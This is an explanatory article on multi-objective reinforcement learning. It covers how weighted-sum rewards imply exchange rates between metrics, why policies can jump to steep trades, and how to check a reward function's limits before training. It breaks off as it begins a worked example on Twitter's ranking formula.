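# Detecting when a learned policy gives up a large loss on one metric for a small gain on another

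## What a composite reward trades, and when a trade is a fault

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a formula scores the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Engineers use the method on robots, data centres and large language models. The score is normally a single number, but people care about several things in nearly every real task, so engineers compute the score from several measurements. The way they combine the measurements determines how much of one the trained system will give up for a little more of another.

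### Policies, rewards and metrics

A policy is the rule that training produces. It gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. The reward function is the formula that assigns a number, the reward, to each step of a run. The return is the sum of the rewards over the run, often with later rewards counting for less. Training searches for the policy with the highest average return.

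Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, give the example of a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant. An engineer might grant a positive reward for power output, a negative one for every time step in which farms get too little water, and a large penalty for a flood. The sum is a composite reward: a single training score that combines several component rewards, most often as a weighted sum,

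r = w1·r1 + w2·r2 + … + wK·rK

where each r on the right is a component and each w is its weight. For language models the components are often helpfulness, harmlessness, truthfulness and style, as *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) notes. The list can get long. Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues (2026), in *OCRia-1 Technical Report*, describe a reward with thirty-four terms for a model that transcribes document pages.

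A metric is any measured quantity that people care about, whether or not the reward includes it. For example, crashes per kilometre is a metric for a self-driving car even if the engineers left crashes out of the reward.

### Which trades a weighted sum accepts

An average of sums equals the sum of the averages, so a policy's average composite return is the weighted sum of its average component returns. Hayes and colleagues define an objective's weight as the amount that one unit of that objective adds to the total.

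Take a baseline policy, the one that gains and losses start from, and a second policy that gains g on metric 1 and loses l on metric 2. Suppose that both metrics are components of the reward and that more of each is better. The score changes by w1·g − w2·l. The second policy therefore scores higher whenever

w1·g > w2·l, or equivalently l/g < w1/w2.

The ratio w1/w2 is the implied exchange rate in raw units: the loss on metric 2, per unit gained on metric 1, at which the score stops rising. People usually think in percentages, though. If the baseline levels are m1 and m2, a gain of p percent is worth w1·m1·p/100 and a loss of q percent costs w2·m2·q/100, so the condition becomes

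q/p < (w1·m1)/(w2·m2).

Now suppose the weights are equal and the baselines are 1,000 and 50. The implied exchange rate is 1 in raw units, which looks fair, but 20 in percent. A 1 percent gain on metric 1 is 10 units, so it raises the score as long as metric 2 loses less than 10 units, or 20 percent. If metric 2 loses 10 percent, which is 5 units, the score still rises by 5.

The result in that example depends on the units of metric 2, not on anyone thinking metric 2 unimportant. If metric 2 is recorded in units one tenth the size, its baseline reads 500. With equal weights, the 10 percent loss then subtracts 50 points while the gain adds only 10, so the score falls. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) makes the same point about training losses with several components. Uniform weights work when the components are on comparable scales,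 but otherwise one component dominates and the others have almost no effect on the optimisation.

The percentage exchange rate also changes as the policy changes, because a weighted sum gives every unit of a metric the same weight, however few remain. Once metric 2 has fallen to 25 units, a 1 percent gain on metric 1 still offsets a loss of about 10 units, which is now 40 percent of metric 2. If a metric is missing from the reward, its weight is zero, so the implied exchange rate is infinite and no loss on that metric lowers the reward.

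In a sample configuration from *DCcluster-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for scheduling work across data centres, these rates can't be worked out from the weights alone. The weights are 0.4 for energy cost, 0.3 for carbon emissions, 0.2 for breaches of service agreements and 0.1 for transmission cost, so energy cost appears to matter most. But each component also has its own scaling: a factor of 10,000 for energy cost, a factor of 100 for carbon and a penalty of 5 per breach. If the two factors divide the raw amounts, as their names suggest, a unit of money counts for 0.00004 and a kilogram of carbon dioxide for 0.003. A policy then earns more reward by spending up to 75 units of money to avoid one kilogram, and up to 25,000 to avoid one breach. Those rates may be sensible for some operators.

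### The trades on offer

The acceptance rule identifies the trades that would raise the score. Whether such a trade comes up in training depends on which policies are possible, so Hayes and colleagues warn that outcomes need not be proportional to the weights. Doubling the reward for power output, for example, will not in general double the power.

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. Moving along the front to improve one metric always worsens at least one other. A policy that maximises a weighted sum with positive weights must lie on the front, because any policy that dominated it would score higher. The weights determine where on the front it lies.

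The amount lost on one objective per unit gained on another can vary greatly along the Pareto front. Giovannelli, Raimundo and Vicente (2025), in *Pareto sensitivity, most-changing sub-fronts, and knee solutions*, discuss "knees", points from which a small improvement on any objective means a large deterioration on at least one other. They connect knees to proper efficiency, a condition introduced by the operations researcher Arthur Geoffrion, which requires the loss per unit gained to stay below some finite bound. *Towards multiobjective optimization and control of smart grids* (2019) calculates such a bound for one compromise between two objectives in running an electricity network. Gaining a unit on one objective means losing at most 4.74 units on the other, and the bound in the opposite direction is 0.211. Both rates are in raw units. Proper efficiency guarantees that a bound exists at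 such a point, but not that losing 4.74 units to gain one is worthwhile.

### Steep trades, jumps and losses that buy nothing

An engineer who finds a large loss on one metric and a small gain on another may be looking at a steep trade, a jump, or a loss that contributes nothing to the gain. It is important to distinguish these because their remedies differ.

The observed exchange rate between two actual policies is the loss on one metric per unit of gain on the other. A trade is steep if this rate exceeds the trade-off limit, L, the largest rate that the people responsible for the system accept. The definition applies whether the change happened abruptly or over thousands of training steps.

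A jump is a large change in a metric that follows from a very small change in a weight, a reward or the training. *IncentRL* (2026) gives a nearly minimal example, in which a system chooses once between two actions. The first action earns no task reward but exactly matches a preferred pattern of outcomes. The second earns a task reward of 1 but departs from the pattern, which carries a penalty of log 4 multiplied by a weight β. The first action therefore scores 0 and the second scores 1 − β·log 4, so the better choice switches at β = 1/log 4, about 0.721. As β rises past that value, the task return of the better choice drops from 1 to 0.

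The best achievable composite score has no such break. It shrinks smoothly to zero as β approaches the threshold and then stays there. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves more generally that a small change in the reward changes the optimal value by at most a proportionate amount, while the optimal policy may switch abruptly. Ties between actions are a large part of the reason, as the next section explains. Someone monitoring only the composite score would therefore see no sudden change at the weight where the task return drops to zero.

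People use "discontinuous" loosely for a steep trade, one where the loss is far out of proportion to the gain. Strictly, it means that the curve of a metric against a weight has a jump in it. Neither implies the other. For example, the curve jumps at the threshold in *IncentRL*, but the system there gives up 1 unit of task return and avoids about 1.39 units of cost, an exchange rate of 0.72 that many people would accept.

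In practice the strict sense is hard to establish. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reports experiments with an agent that had to reach a goal and avoid lava, using nine penalty weights from 0 to 1. With an ordinary weighted sum of rewards, the smallest non-zero weight, 0.01, was enough to bring lava visits close to their minimum. The curve might break between 0 and 0.01 or just fall very fast, but the difference matters little to an engineer who hoped to adjust the agent's behavior gradually by changing the weight.

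When a new policy is worse on one metric and no better on any other, it has made no trade, and there is no exchange rate to compute. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a clear case when it compared an equally weighted reward with three re-weighted ones. For a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, equal weighting gave better results on every quality dimension, including whichever one the other rewards emphasised. The equally weighted policy would therefore have scored higher on the re-weighted rewards too, under any positive weights, so training on those rewards missed a policy that scores higher on them. Adjusting the weights to make the trade "fairer" would not address that failure. Re-weighting worked more as expected for a Qwen model in the same study, partly steering it in the intended direction, with side effects elsewhere.

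### Why ten for one may be right

A delivery fleet that drives 10 percent slower and has 1 percent fewer crashes has lost ten times as much as it gained, in percentage terms. If it had 1,000 crashes a year, it now avoids ten of them, and many people would think that worth the lost speed. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) make the general point in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that when people want both quantities, giving up some of one for the other can leave everyone better off.

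So a fault exists only relative to a stated limit. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, describes a value trade-off as the gain on one objective that compensates for a lesser achievement on another, and L is the same idea turned into a threshold. Go back to the baselines of 1,000 and 50, where the implied exchange rate is 20 in percent and the policy has traded at 10. With L at 5, the policy has made a steep trade. With L at 15 it has not, but the reward function still has a fault, because it would have accepted something worse. With L at 25 there is nothing to complain about in either. (The later section on checking the reward function before training takes up how to set L.)

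The people who bear the consequences should choose L. Hayes and colleagues object that an engineer who picks the weights is implicitly guessing at preferences that, in the reservoir case, a government should state.

Knox and colleagues were able to estimate the tolerated crash rate for nine published driving reward functions, one of them for a racing game. In every case, the rate was at least as high as that of legally drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17. The usual defence of a light crash penalty is that a heavy one teaches a policy to stay parked early in training. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a light penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves, which seems right to the extent that the light penalty is temporary.

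Their survey also includes a case where L should be zero. Thirteen of the nineteen papers they reviewed rewarded behaviour that merely tends to accompany good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane. Lane-centring has no value in itself, so a policy that gives up any safety for more of it makes a bad trade, however small the loss is relative to the gain.

### Symptoms

A training log cannot supply L, but it can give a reason to check for a bad trade. The clearest warning is a total reward that rises while one metric falls sharply. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) trained a search agent, a language model that looks things up before answering. The reward added marks for correct answers and for answers grounded in the retrieved text, and subtracted penalties for excessive, repeated or malformed searches. By step 1,000 the training score had climbed to about 0.50. Between steps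 500 and 1,000, exact-match accuracy on held-out questions fell from about 26.8 to 19.9 percent, a loss of roughly a quarter. Overfitting to the training questions could produce similar curves, so this pattern alone does not establish a bad trade. But grounding had reached about 88 percent in the meantime, which suggests that the extra reward was coming from grounding.

Someone will notice such a trade only if they record the components separately. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, recommend reporting a policy's return separately for each component. They trained agents on four simulated control tasks with a blend of task reward and safety reward. As they increased the weight on safety, violations soon dropped, but further increases quickly worsened task performance. In a single combined figure,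 the drop in violations would have masked the loss in task performance.

Another warning sign is that one component dominates the reward, but measuring this by the component's share of the total can mislead. Many current methods for language models generate a group of answers to the same prompt and reinforce the ones that score above the rest. If one component gives every answer 0.90 and another varies between 0 and 0.10, the constant component supplies at least nine tenths of the reward but has no effect on how the answers rank. A component's influence depends on both its weight and how much it varies. Rangapur and colleagues saw this in one of their runs, where the formatting term became the largest contribution to the ranking within ten steps, the table term's contribution fell by half, and the table scores got worse. *GDPO* (2026) adds that when one objective is much easier than the others,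 the model often concentrates on it regardless of the weights.

The last symptom appears only on retraining, when a small change in the reward weights produces a different kind of behaviour. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a small grid world in which a submarine weighs the value of treasure against the time to reach it, with treasure on both the left and the right. Neighbouring points on the Pareto front can belong to policies that head in opposite directions, even though their scores are almost the same. The direction matters if the waters on the left belong to another country, but no metric in the table records it. A new random seed can also change the submarine's direction, so an engineer should retrain a few times with the same weights before attributing the change to them.

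## Why a policy can lose much to gain little

A small change in the weights can produce a very different policy even when every part of the reward changes smoothly. This can happen with only two policies to choose from.

### A switch between two policies

Suppose policy A reaches 100 on both metrics, while policy B reaches 101 on metric 1 and 90 on metric 2. The composite reward is w times metric 1 plus (1 − w) times metric 2, with w between 0 and 1. A scores 100 whatever w is. B scores 101w + 90(1 − w), which is 90 + 11w, so B scores higher than A when w exceeds 10/11, or about 0.909.

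B scores 99.9 at w = 0.90, where A is still the best policy, and 100.12 at w = 0.92, where B is the best. By raising the weight 0.02, the engineer has given up 10 percent of metric 2 to gain 1 percent on metric 1. Raising it from 0.10 to 0.90, forty times as far, would not have changed which policy is best.

As in the *IncentRL* example, the metrics jump but the best available score does not. The metrics jump because no policy lies between A and B for training to pass through.

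The switch happens when the implied exchange rate, w/(1 − w), equals 10, the observed exchange rate between the two policies. If the trade-off limit is 5, the reward function is already too permissive at w = 0.85, where the implied rate is about 5.7, even though the engineer still gets policy A.

### Dented fronts

An intermediate policy does not necessarily make the jump smaller. For example, policy C reaches 100.4 on metric 1 and 95.5 on metric 2. C beats A on metric 1 and beats B on metric 2, so neither dominates it and it lies on the Pareto front. But no weight w makes C the best of the three, because it outscores A only when w is above 0.918 and outscores B only when w is below 0.902.

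Moving from A to C loses 4.5 units of metric 2 for a gain of 0.4, or 11.25 units lost per unit gained. Moving from C to B loses another 5.5 units for a gain of 0.6, or about 9.2 per unit. Because the second step loses less per unit gained, any reward that makes the move to C worthwhile also makes the move from C to B worthwhile. On a plot of the two metrics, the front has a dent at C, where metric 2 is 95.5 and the straight line from A to B is at 96.

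If we replace C with C′ (100.6, 97), which lies above the line, the first leg loses 5 units of metric 2 per unit gained and the second loses 17.5. Because the second rate is higher, C′ is the best policy for w between about 0.833 and 0.946, where the first leg is worthwhile but the second isn't. As w increases, metric 2 drops by 3 units at the lower of these weights and by 7 at the higher, instead of by 10 all at once. Moving w from 0.90 to 0.92 doesn't change the best policy.

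Das and Dennis (1997), in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, gave a geometrical argument for why weighted sums reach every part of a Pareto front only if the front is convex, meaning it has no dents. If the whole front curves inward, a weighted sum can select only its two end points.

Das and Dennis also explained why evenly spaced weights give unevenly spaced outcomes even on a front without dents. The weight sets a slope, and the best policy is at the point where the front has that slope. Suppose a smooth front runs from A to B, and gaining t units of metric 1 loses 10t² units of metric 2. If w is the weight on metric 1, the best t is w/(20(1 − w)), up to a maximum of 1. Of the eleven weights 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, nine give a t of 0.2 or less, and only weights above 0.8 reach the remaining four fifths of the range. But raising w from 0.90 to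 0.92 on this front lowers metric 2 by only about 1.3 units, compared with 10 when A and B are the only options.

Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues brought the problem of dents in the Pareto front to reinforcement learning in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts* (2008). "Scalarisation" means combining several objectives into one number. The paper argues that designers should train a set of policies that approximates the front, and it provides three test problems with known fronts.

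Later experiments with trained agents support this, at least in small problems. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) used a version of the submarine task with a dented front, where more valuable treasure lies farther away and each step loses a point. They trained agents at eleven weightings for 400,000 steps each, using ten random seeds. They also tried a nonlinear way of combining the objectives and a second, larger environment. Results depended heavily on the shape of the front, and the methods favoured certain regions of it. The agents also often lost good solutions they had found earlier in training.

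A nonlinear scoring formula can in principle find policies where the trade-off curve bends inward, but it makes training harder. Standard algorithms rely on the total score being a sum of step-by-step rewards, and *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024) notes that this no longer holds when a nonlinear formula is applied to the totals. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an attempt to use a formula that focuses most on whichever objective is doing worst. Adapting it to a common training algorithm introduced more noise than the algorithm's safeguards could control.

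### Policies that randomise

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, dispute that dents are the problem. A policy that behaves like A in 60 percent of runs and like B in 40 percent averages 100.4 on metric 1, which matches C, and 96 on metric 2, which beats it. If such mixtures count as policies, C is no longer on the front and the dent disappears. Lu and colleagues prove the stronger result that the achievable averages still form a set without dents when the policy only randomises its action in each state, with no memory of a coin toss at the start.

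This doesn't remove the jumps, as their example shows. It has two states with two actions in each, so there are four policies that never randomise. The rewards that Lu and colleagues list give average outcomes, starting from one of the states, of (4, 8.5), (6.5, 8), (10, 2.5) and (12.5, 2). As the weight on the first objective rises past one half, the best policy switches from (6.5, 8) to (12.5, 2), and the second objective falls by three quarters. The policy at (10, 2.5) is in the same position as C. None of the other three dominates it, but it lies below a line joining two of them, so no weight makes it the best policy.

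The randomised policies on the line from (6.5, 8) to (12.5, 2) are optimal only when the weight is exactly one half. At that weight they all tie, so an engineer who wanted one of them would get an arbitrary point on the line. Lu and colleagues conclude that almost every weight leads to a corner of the front, and that slightly changing any of the remaining weights does too.

Both sides are right, but about different sets of policies. Which set matters depends on whether people care only about averages. If the result of each run matters, choosing randomly between A and B is a poor substitute for C, because four runs in ten still lose 10 units of metric 2.

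### Ties between actions

The policies so far came from a short list. In a real task, a policy makes a long series of choices, and a switch can happen at any of them. Xu's theorem covers this case. It concerns the Q-value of an action, the return from taking that action now and acting optimally afterward. An optimal policy takes an action with the highest Q-value in each state.

Xu assumes that the states and actions form compact spaces (roughly, bounded ones that include their own edges), that rewards and transition probabilities vary continuously, and that a discount factor γ below 1 shrinks the reward at each later step. Language models meet the first two conditions because their vocabulary is finite and so is the set of texts up to a maximum length, but a robot may not meet them. For example, if a reward rises as a car stops closer to a line but drops to zero if the car touches it, there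 is no best place to stop, because a closer one always exists.

Under these assumptions, if a change in the reward function alters no single reward by more than δ, it alters no optimal Q-value by more than δ/(1 − γ). The proof is short. A Q-value is the immediate reward plus γ times the average of the best Q-value at the next step. Call the largest change in any Q-value D. The immediate reward contributes at most δ to that change, and the next step contributes at most γD, so

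D ≤ δ + γD, and therefore D ≤ δ/(1 − γ).

If the reward changes by at most ε at each step, no Q-value changes by more than ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε when γ = 0.99. This bound is infinite at γ = 1, but for runs of at most T steps, the same reasoning gives a bound of Tε.

No such bound holds for the policy. Suppose that two actions tie for the highest Q-value in some state, and that the policy takes the first. Xu raises the Q-value of the second action by a small amount ε and leaves the others unchanged. He then works backwards through the Q-value equation to find a reward function that produces these new values. This reward function differs from the original by at most ε(1 + γ) and makes the second action the only best one. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, so can the change in reward that flips the choice. Randomising among the tied actions does not help. If m actions tie and the policy gives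 each an equal chance, the distance between the old and new action probabilities is (m − 1)/m, which is at least one half.

Exact ties are rare in practice, but the value bound also covers near-ties. If the best action leads the runner-up by a margin Δ, changing the reward by up to δ per step can close the gap by at most 2δ/(1 − γ), so the best action stays the best as long as δ is below Δ(1 − γ)/2. In long tasks, where γ is close to 1, this limit can be very small even when the lead looks large. With γ = 0.99 and a lead of 1 point, it is 0.005 per step.

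Xu constructs the disturbance specifically to flip the action, so his theorem shows that some tiny change flips it, not that every tiny change does. A change that raises the scores of both tied actions equally has no effect. The theorem also concerns actions, not metrics. Two tied actions may differ only by a synonym, in which case the switch makes no noticeable difference. A large loss requires options that are close in composite score but far apart on some metric, as A and B are.

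The best policy barely changes with the reward, except at ties. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu, 2024) describes the typical pattern as continuous stretches separated by a few breaks. In one example, an agent earns c times its horizontal position. It should go right for any positive c and left for any negative c, so the only break is at zero. In another, the reward stays fixed, and the agent can collect 10 points if it can outrun a treadmill but only 1 point if it can't. A slight change in the treadmill's speed can therefore reverse the best route. When a policy jumps, a change in the environment may have caused it.

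### Turning the step into a slope

A common way to soften these switches is entropy regularization. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions, and the engineer adds it to the reward, multiplied by a number α called the temperature. In a single choice between A and B, the best policy then picks B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(B's score − A's score)/α)).

At w = 0.92, B leads by 0.12. The policy chooses B 77 percent of the time with α = 0.1 and 53 percent of the time with α = 1. The table compares these rates with those at w = 0.90, where B trails by 0.1.

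| Temperature | Chance of B at w = 0.90 | Chance of B at w = 0.92 | Average metric 2 at w = 0.90 | Average metric 2 at w = 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 100 | 90 |
| 0.1 | 27% | 77% | 97.3 | 92.3 |
| 1 | 48% | 53% | 95.2 | 94.7 |

Xu proves that this works in general. When the reward changes by δ, the action probabilities in any state move by a distance of at most δ/(2α(1 − γ)). But they may still change sharply. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, the bound allows a complete switch when the reward changes by 0.002.

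The drawback is that the policy no longer maximises the composite score. In the example, the average score falls only slightly, from 100.12 to 100.06 at w = 0.92 and α = 1. In a choice between two options, the loss can never exceed α times the logarithm of 2, or about 0.69 at α = 1. This limit rises with the number of options, and a language model chooses among many possible words at every step. Xu warns that such a policy can become less decisive and may keep giving some probability to subtly wrong answers.

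The result looks worse in the metrics than in the score. At w = 0.90, the unsmoothed policy is A and loses nothing, but the policy at α = 1 gives up 4.75 units of metric 2 to gain 0.475 of metric 1, which is still a ratio of ten to one. Any mixture of A and B has the same ratio relative to A, so entropy regularization removes the jump but not the steep trade. It can also introduce the trade at weights where it would not otherwise occur.

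Lu and colleagues propose a similar remedy. They add a strongly concave function of the action probabilities, such as entropy, to every reward. Each weight then leads to its own randomised policy, instead of nearly all weights leading to the corners. On simulated robots, their algorithm gave more consistent results across random seeds than other methods based on weighted sums.

Language model training more often penalizes drift from the starting model. This penalty also smooths the switch, but it changes the value of w at which the switch happens. If the starting model picks B only 1 percent of the time and the penalty has a strength of 0.1, the best policy at w = 0.92 picks B about 3 percent of the time. It does not pick B half the time until w is about 0.951. A permissive reward can therefore go unnoticed until someone relaxes the penalty, because the starting model rarely picks B.

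### Steps inside the reward

So far the reward has been smooth, and the jumps have come from choosing the best policy. Many reward functions also contain steps, which can let a policy raise its reward by losing much on one metric to gain little on another, even at weights that look harmless.

Take a bonus of b points for reaching a threshold on metric 1. A policy that gains g units and thereby crosses the threshold earns w1·g + b, so the trade raises the score whenever

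l/g < w1/w2 + b/(w2·g),

where l is the loss on metric 2. The last term grows without limit as g shrinks. Just below the threshold, then, an arbitrarily small gain can justify a large loss. With equal weights of 0.5, A beats B by 4.5 points. If the engineer adds a bonus of 5 points for reaching 101 on metric 1, B wins by half a point. If the threshold is 101.01 instead, B misses the bonus and A wins again.

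A one-off bonus for finishing a task works the same way. Suppose a robot earns 5 points for reaching its goal and loses 0.1 points for each unit of damage on the way, and the only route causes 51 units. The robot would lose 5.1 points to damage, so it does best to stay where it is. If the engineer lowers the penalty to 0.098 points per unit, the robot would lose just under 5 points and should go, which raises the damage from 0 to 51 units.

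Clipping, which caps how much a component can contribute, causes the opposite problem, because losses within the clipped range don't lower the reward. If the reward counts metric 2 only up to 90, A's extra 10 units add nothing and B scores higher at every positive w. With equal weights, B scores higher once the cap falls below 91. Limiting the size of a penalty has the same effect at the other end of the range, because further harm doesn't lower the reward once a policy has incurred the maximum penalty.

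Thresholds can also break up the front. In *GraphAllocBench*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulate a city where a policy allocates resources and the designer builds the objectives from simple functions, including ones that round up or down. They note that designers can deliberately produce fronts made of several separate segments. A policy can't move gradually from one segment to the next, so a change in weight that takes it across the gap must produce a jump in the objectives.

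Pass-fail rewards cause trouble by creating ties. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, every route to a correct answer earns the same. Xu argues that this makes abrupt switches more common, because any small extra term then determines which of a huge number of otherwise equal options earns the most. He cites a reward by Aggarwal and Welleck that subtracts 0.0003 for each token (a word or part of a word) by which the model's reasoning misses a requested length. Missing by 100 tokens lowers the reward by 0.03, which is small next to the 1 point for a correct answer but enough to separate two correct answers. The model learned to follow the requested length without becoming less accurate, so an abrupt switch can be what the engineer wants.

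Xu reports that Fu and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to reason about mathematics. Its accuracy rose from 13.6 to 28.4 percent, while the share of answers that met all of the user's other instructions fell from 16.0 to 10.5 percent. Xu attributes the fall to a reward that counted only correctness, so following the other instructions did not affect the score. That may be right, but a real conflict between reasoning well and following instructions could produce the same figures. If Xu is right, adding a small reward for following instructions should recover most of the loss with almost no drop in accuracy.

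Choosing actions by a threshold can also cause needless losses. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a small problem with random outcomes, where the rule is to minimise time among the actions whose average result on the main objective meets a threshold. This rule picks a policy that another available policy dominates, so the loss brings no gain in return. The loss comes entirely from applying the threshold separately at each decision.

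### When training stops short of the optimum

One objection to much of this is that real training never reaches the exact optimum. It takes a limited number of noisy steps from some starting point, so a theorem about optimal policies may be of little use for understanding the policies people actually get.

The objection is correct that, strictly speaking, the chance of choosing B never jumps as w changes, but the change becomes steeper with more training. In the simplest possible training on the choice between A and B, the policy has one adjustable number that sets the chance of B, and each update moves that number in the direction that most increases the average score. The policy starts from even odds, and the amount of training is the number of updates times the step size. After 10 units of training, the chance of B is 44 percent at w = 0.90 and 57 percent at w = 0.92. After 100 units,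 it is 13 percent and 89 percent, and after 1,000 units, it is 1 percent and 99 percent.

The same calculation suggests why such trades often appear suddenly during a run. Fix w at 0.92 and let the policy start with a 1 percent chance of B. It needs about 790 units of training to get to 10 percent, and only about 220 more to get from there to 90 percent. For most of the run metric 2 hardly moves, and then it falls by about 8 units in a short time, although nobody has touched the reward. (Methods that rescale rewards during training change these times, which matters when looking for the cause of a bad trade.)

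Imprecise training also widens the range of weights at which the outcome is uncertain. If an algorithm can't reliably distinguish policies whose scores differ by less than 0.1, it may return either A or B anywhere between w = 0.900 and w = 0.918, possibly depending on the random seed. Similarly, Xu says that noise from sampling small batches of data constantly disturbs the policy, which can keep training from settling where options nearly tie. In his retraining experiments, described in a later section, he found large shifts after small changes to the reward.

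The objection does matter for predicting the weight at which a jump will occur. For a policy that starts with a 1 percent chance of B and gets 1,000 units of training, B reaches even odds only if w is above about 0.919, not 0.909. With 100 units, it falls short even at w = 1, where metric 2 has no weight. A short training run can therefore make a reward look safe when a longer one would move the policy all the way to B.

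## Checking the reward function before training

An engineer can use the reward formula to work out which trades would increase the reward, without training a policy. This is a good place to start because the answer doesn't depend on how long training lasts or where it begins. The engineer first needs limits on acceptable trades to compare the formula with.

### Setting the limits

A trade-off limit should specify which metric may fall, which must rise in return, the units and the baseline. For example, people might accept a 5 percent loss on metric 2 for each 1 percent gain on metric 1, with the earlier baselines of 1,000 for metric 1 and 50 for metric 2. One percent of metric 1 is 10 units and 5 percent of metric 2 is 2.5 units, so the limit is 0.25 units of metric 2 per unit of metric 1. The engineer can compare this limit with w1/w2, which is 1 when the weights are equal, or four times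 the limit.

The baseline matters because the trades people accept can depend on where they start. In *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to practice at Google, Zinkevich describes a team choosing between two systems. System A has 1 million daily users and earns $4 million a day, while system B has 2 million daily users and earns $2 million a day. Zinkevich thinks a team running either system would be unlikely to switch to the other.

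Moving from A to B loses $2 of daily revenue per extra user, so a team that refuses has a limit below $2 per user. Moving from B to A loses half a user per extra dollar, so a team that refuses has a limit below half a user per dollar. No weighted sum fits both refusals, because whichever system the team is running, B scores higher if the weights make a user worth more than $2 and A scores higher if they make a user worth less.

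Both switches look favorable in percentages. Each doubles one metric and halves the other, so it loses half a percent for every percent it gains. Raw units are safer when changes are this large.

Zinkevich attributes the reluctance to the risk that a predicted change in a metric won't happen. If that is the only reason, the two limits should move closer together once the team has run both systems for a while. The team should therefore record any allowance for uncertain forecasts separately from the limit, and reconsider the limit when the baseline changes.

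An engineer can check for these conflicts before choosing any weights. If L12 is the most of metric 2 that people would give up per unit gained on metric 1, and L21 is the reverse, the weights must satisfy w1/w2 ≤ L12 and w2/w1 ≤ L21. This is possible only if L12 × L21 is at least 1. In the Google example, the product is less than 2 × 0.5 = 1, so no weights work. With three metrics, L12 × L23 × L31 must also be at least 1, because w1/w2 × w2/w3 × w3/w1 = 1. The same condition applies to every other loop through the metrics. Suitable weights exist if every loop meets it; otherwise, somebody has to relax a limit.

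Choosing who sets the limits can be difficult. For a self-driving car, Knox and colleagues list stakeholders including passengers, taxi companies, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians and nearby residents, and they expect the right balance between them to vary by region. They found no research on measuring how well a reward function fits these groups' interests. If passengers would accept a rate of 8 and residents only 3, the engineer can at least check the reward function against both limits and report which it breaks.

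Many people will struggle to name a rate, but their past decisions can help. In another of Zinkevich's examples, a new feature raises the install rate in an app store, but daily active users fall by 5 percent and the team decides not to launch. If installs had risen by 1 percent, that decision would imply that the team's limit is below a 5 percent loss of daily active users for each 1 percent gain in installs. An approved launch would similarly give a lower bound.

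Laws can also supply bounds. American law forbids drunk driving but lets 16-year-olds drive, so Knox and colleagues use the crash rates of drunk drivers and 16-year-old drivers as very rough bounds on the risk that American society tolerates.

Some people will refuse any trade between metrics. Asking them about small risks can show whether they mean it. Someone who says that no saving of time could justify a crash may still drive to work. Knox and colleagues note that drivers sometimes stay at home in severe weather, which suggests that they weigh the risk on other days and accept it.

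If the refusal to accept any loss stands, L is zero, and no positive weights can represent it. Even a weight ratio of 0.001 permits a loss of 1 unit for any gain above 1,000. The engineer should then set a minimum level for that metric instead of looking for a weight. Zinkevich mentions this approach, in which the system maximises a weighted sum subject to a lower bound on each metric.

### Tabulating the exchange rates

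Next, the engineer lists every component with its weight and divides each weight by that of one reference component. Dividing one of the resulting entries by another gives the rate for that pair, so 60 entries cover all 1,770 pairs in a reward with 60 components.

Another column should contain each component's weight multiplied by its attainable range, which is the gap between the best and worst values that realistic policies reach. A component's influence depends on both its weight and its range.

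The simplest way to estimate each objective's range is to score a few existing policies, such as doing nothing, acting at random and the system now in use. *Non-Extreme Individual Minima for Improved Pareto Front Sampling Efficiency and Decision-Making* (Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp, 2026) describes a more thorough method, which optimises each objective alone and records the resulting values of all the others. The best and worst values recorded for an objective give its range.

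A policy optimised for metric 1 alone will give up any amount of metric 2 for the last small gain, so the worst value recorded for metric 2 may be one nobody would consider. Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp avoid this by keeping small positive weights on the other objectives. In their example with three objectives, increasing these weights improved the worst values significantly and made the best values only slightly worse. In reinforcement learning, each of these optimisations would be a training run, so an engineer may have to start with the rough estimate.

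If the policy can earn a component at every step, the engineer has to multiply it by the number of steps, or the table can be wrong. For example, a bonus of 0.01 per step for staying in the centre of the lane looks tiny beside a crash penalty of 50, but at ten steps a second it adds up to 60 over a ten-minute drive. Outsiders often can't do this calculation because papers leave out the details. Of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined most closely, only one thoroughly described the reward function, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end a run.

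A reward function can also count the same outcome twice. Knox and colleagues give the example of a reward with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs. Both penalize damage to the car, so the total weight on that damage is the sum of the two, once they are in the same units. An engineer who checks only one of the penalties will underestimate how much the policy would give up to avoid damage.

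### A worked table: Twitter's ranking formula

Twitter's formula for ranking posts is a convenient example because it is a weighted sum and the company has published its weights. It orders posts instead of training a policy, but the arithmetic is the same. A model predicts the chance that a user will like a post, reply to it, report it and so on. The formula multiplies each chance by a weight and adds the results, and posts with higher totals appear higher in the feed.

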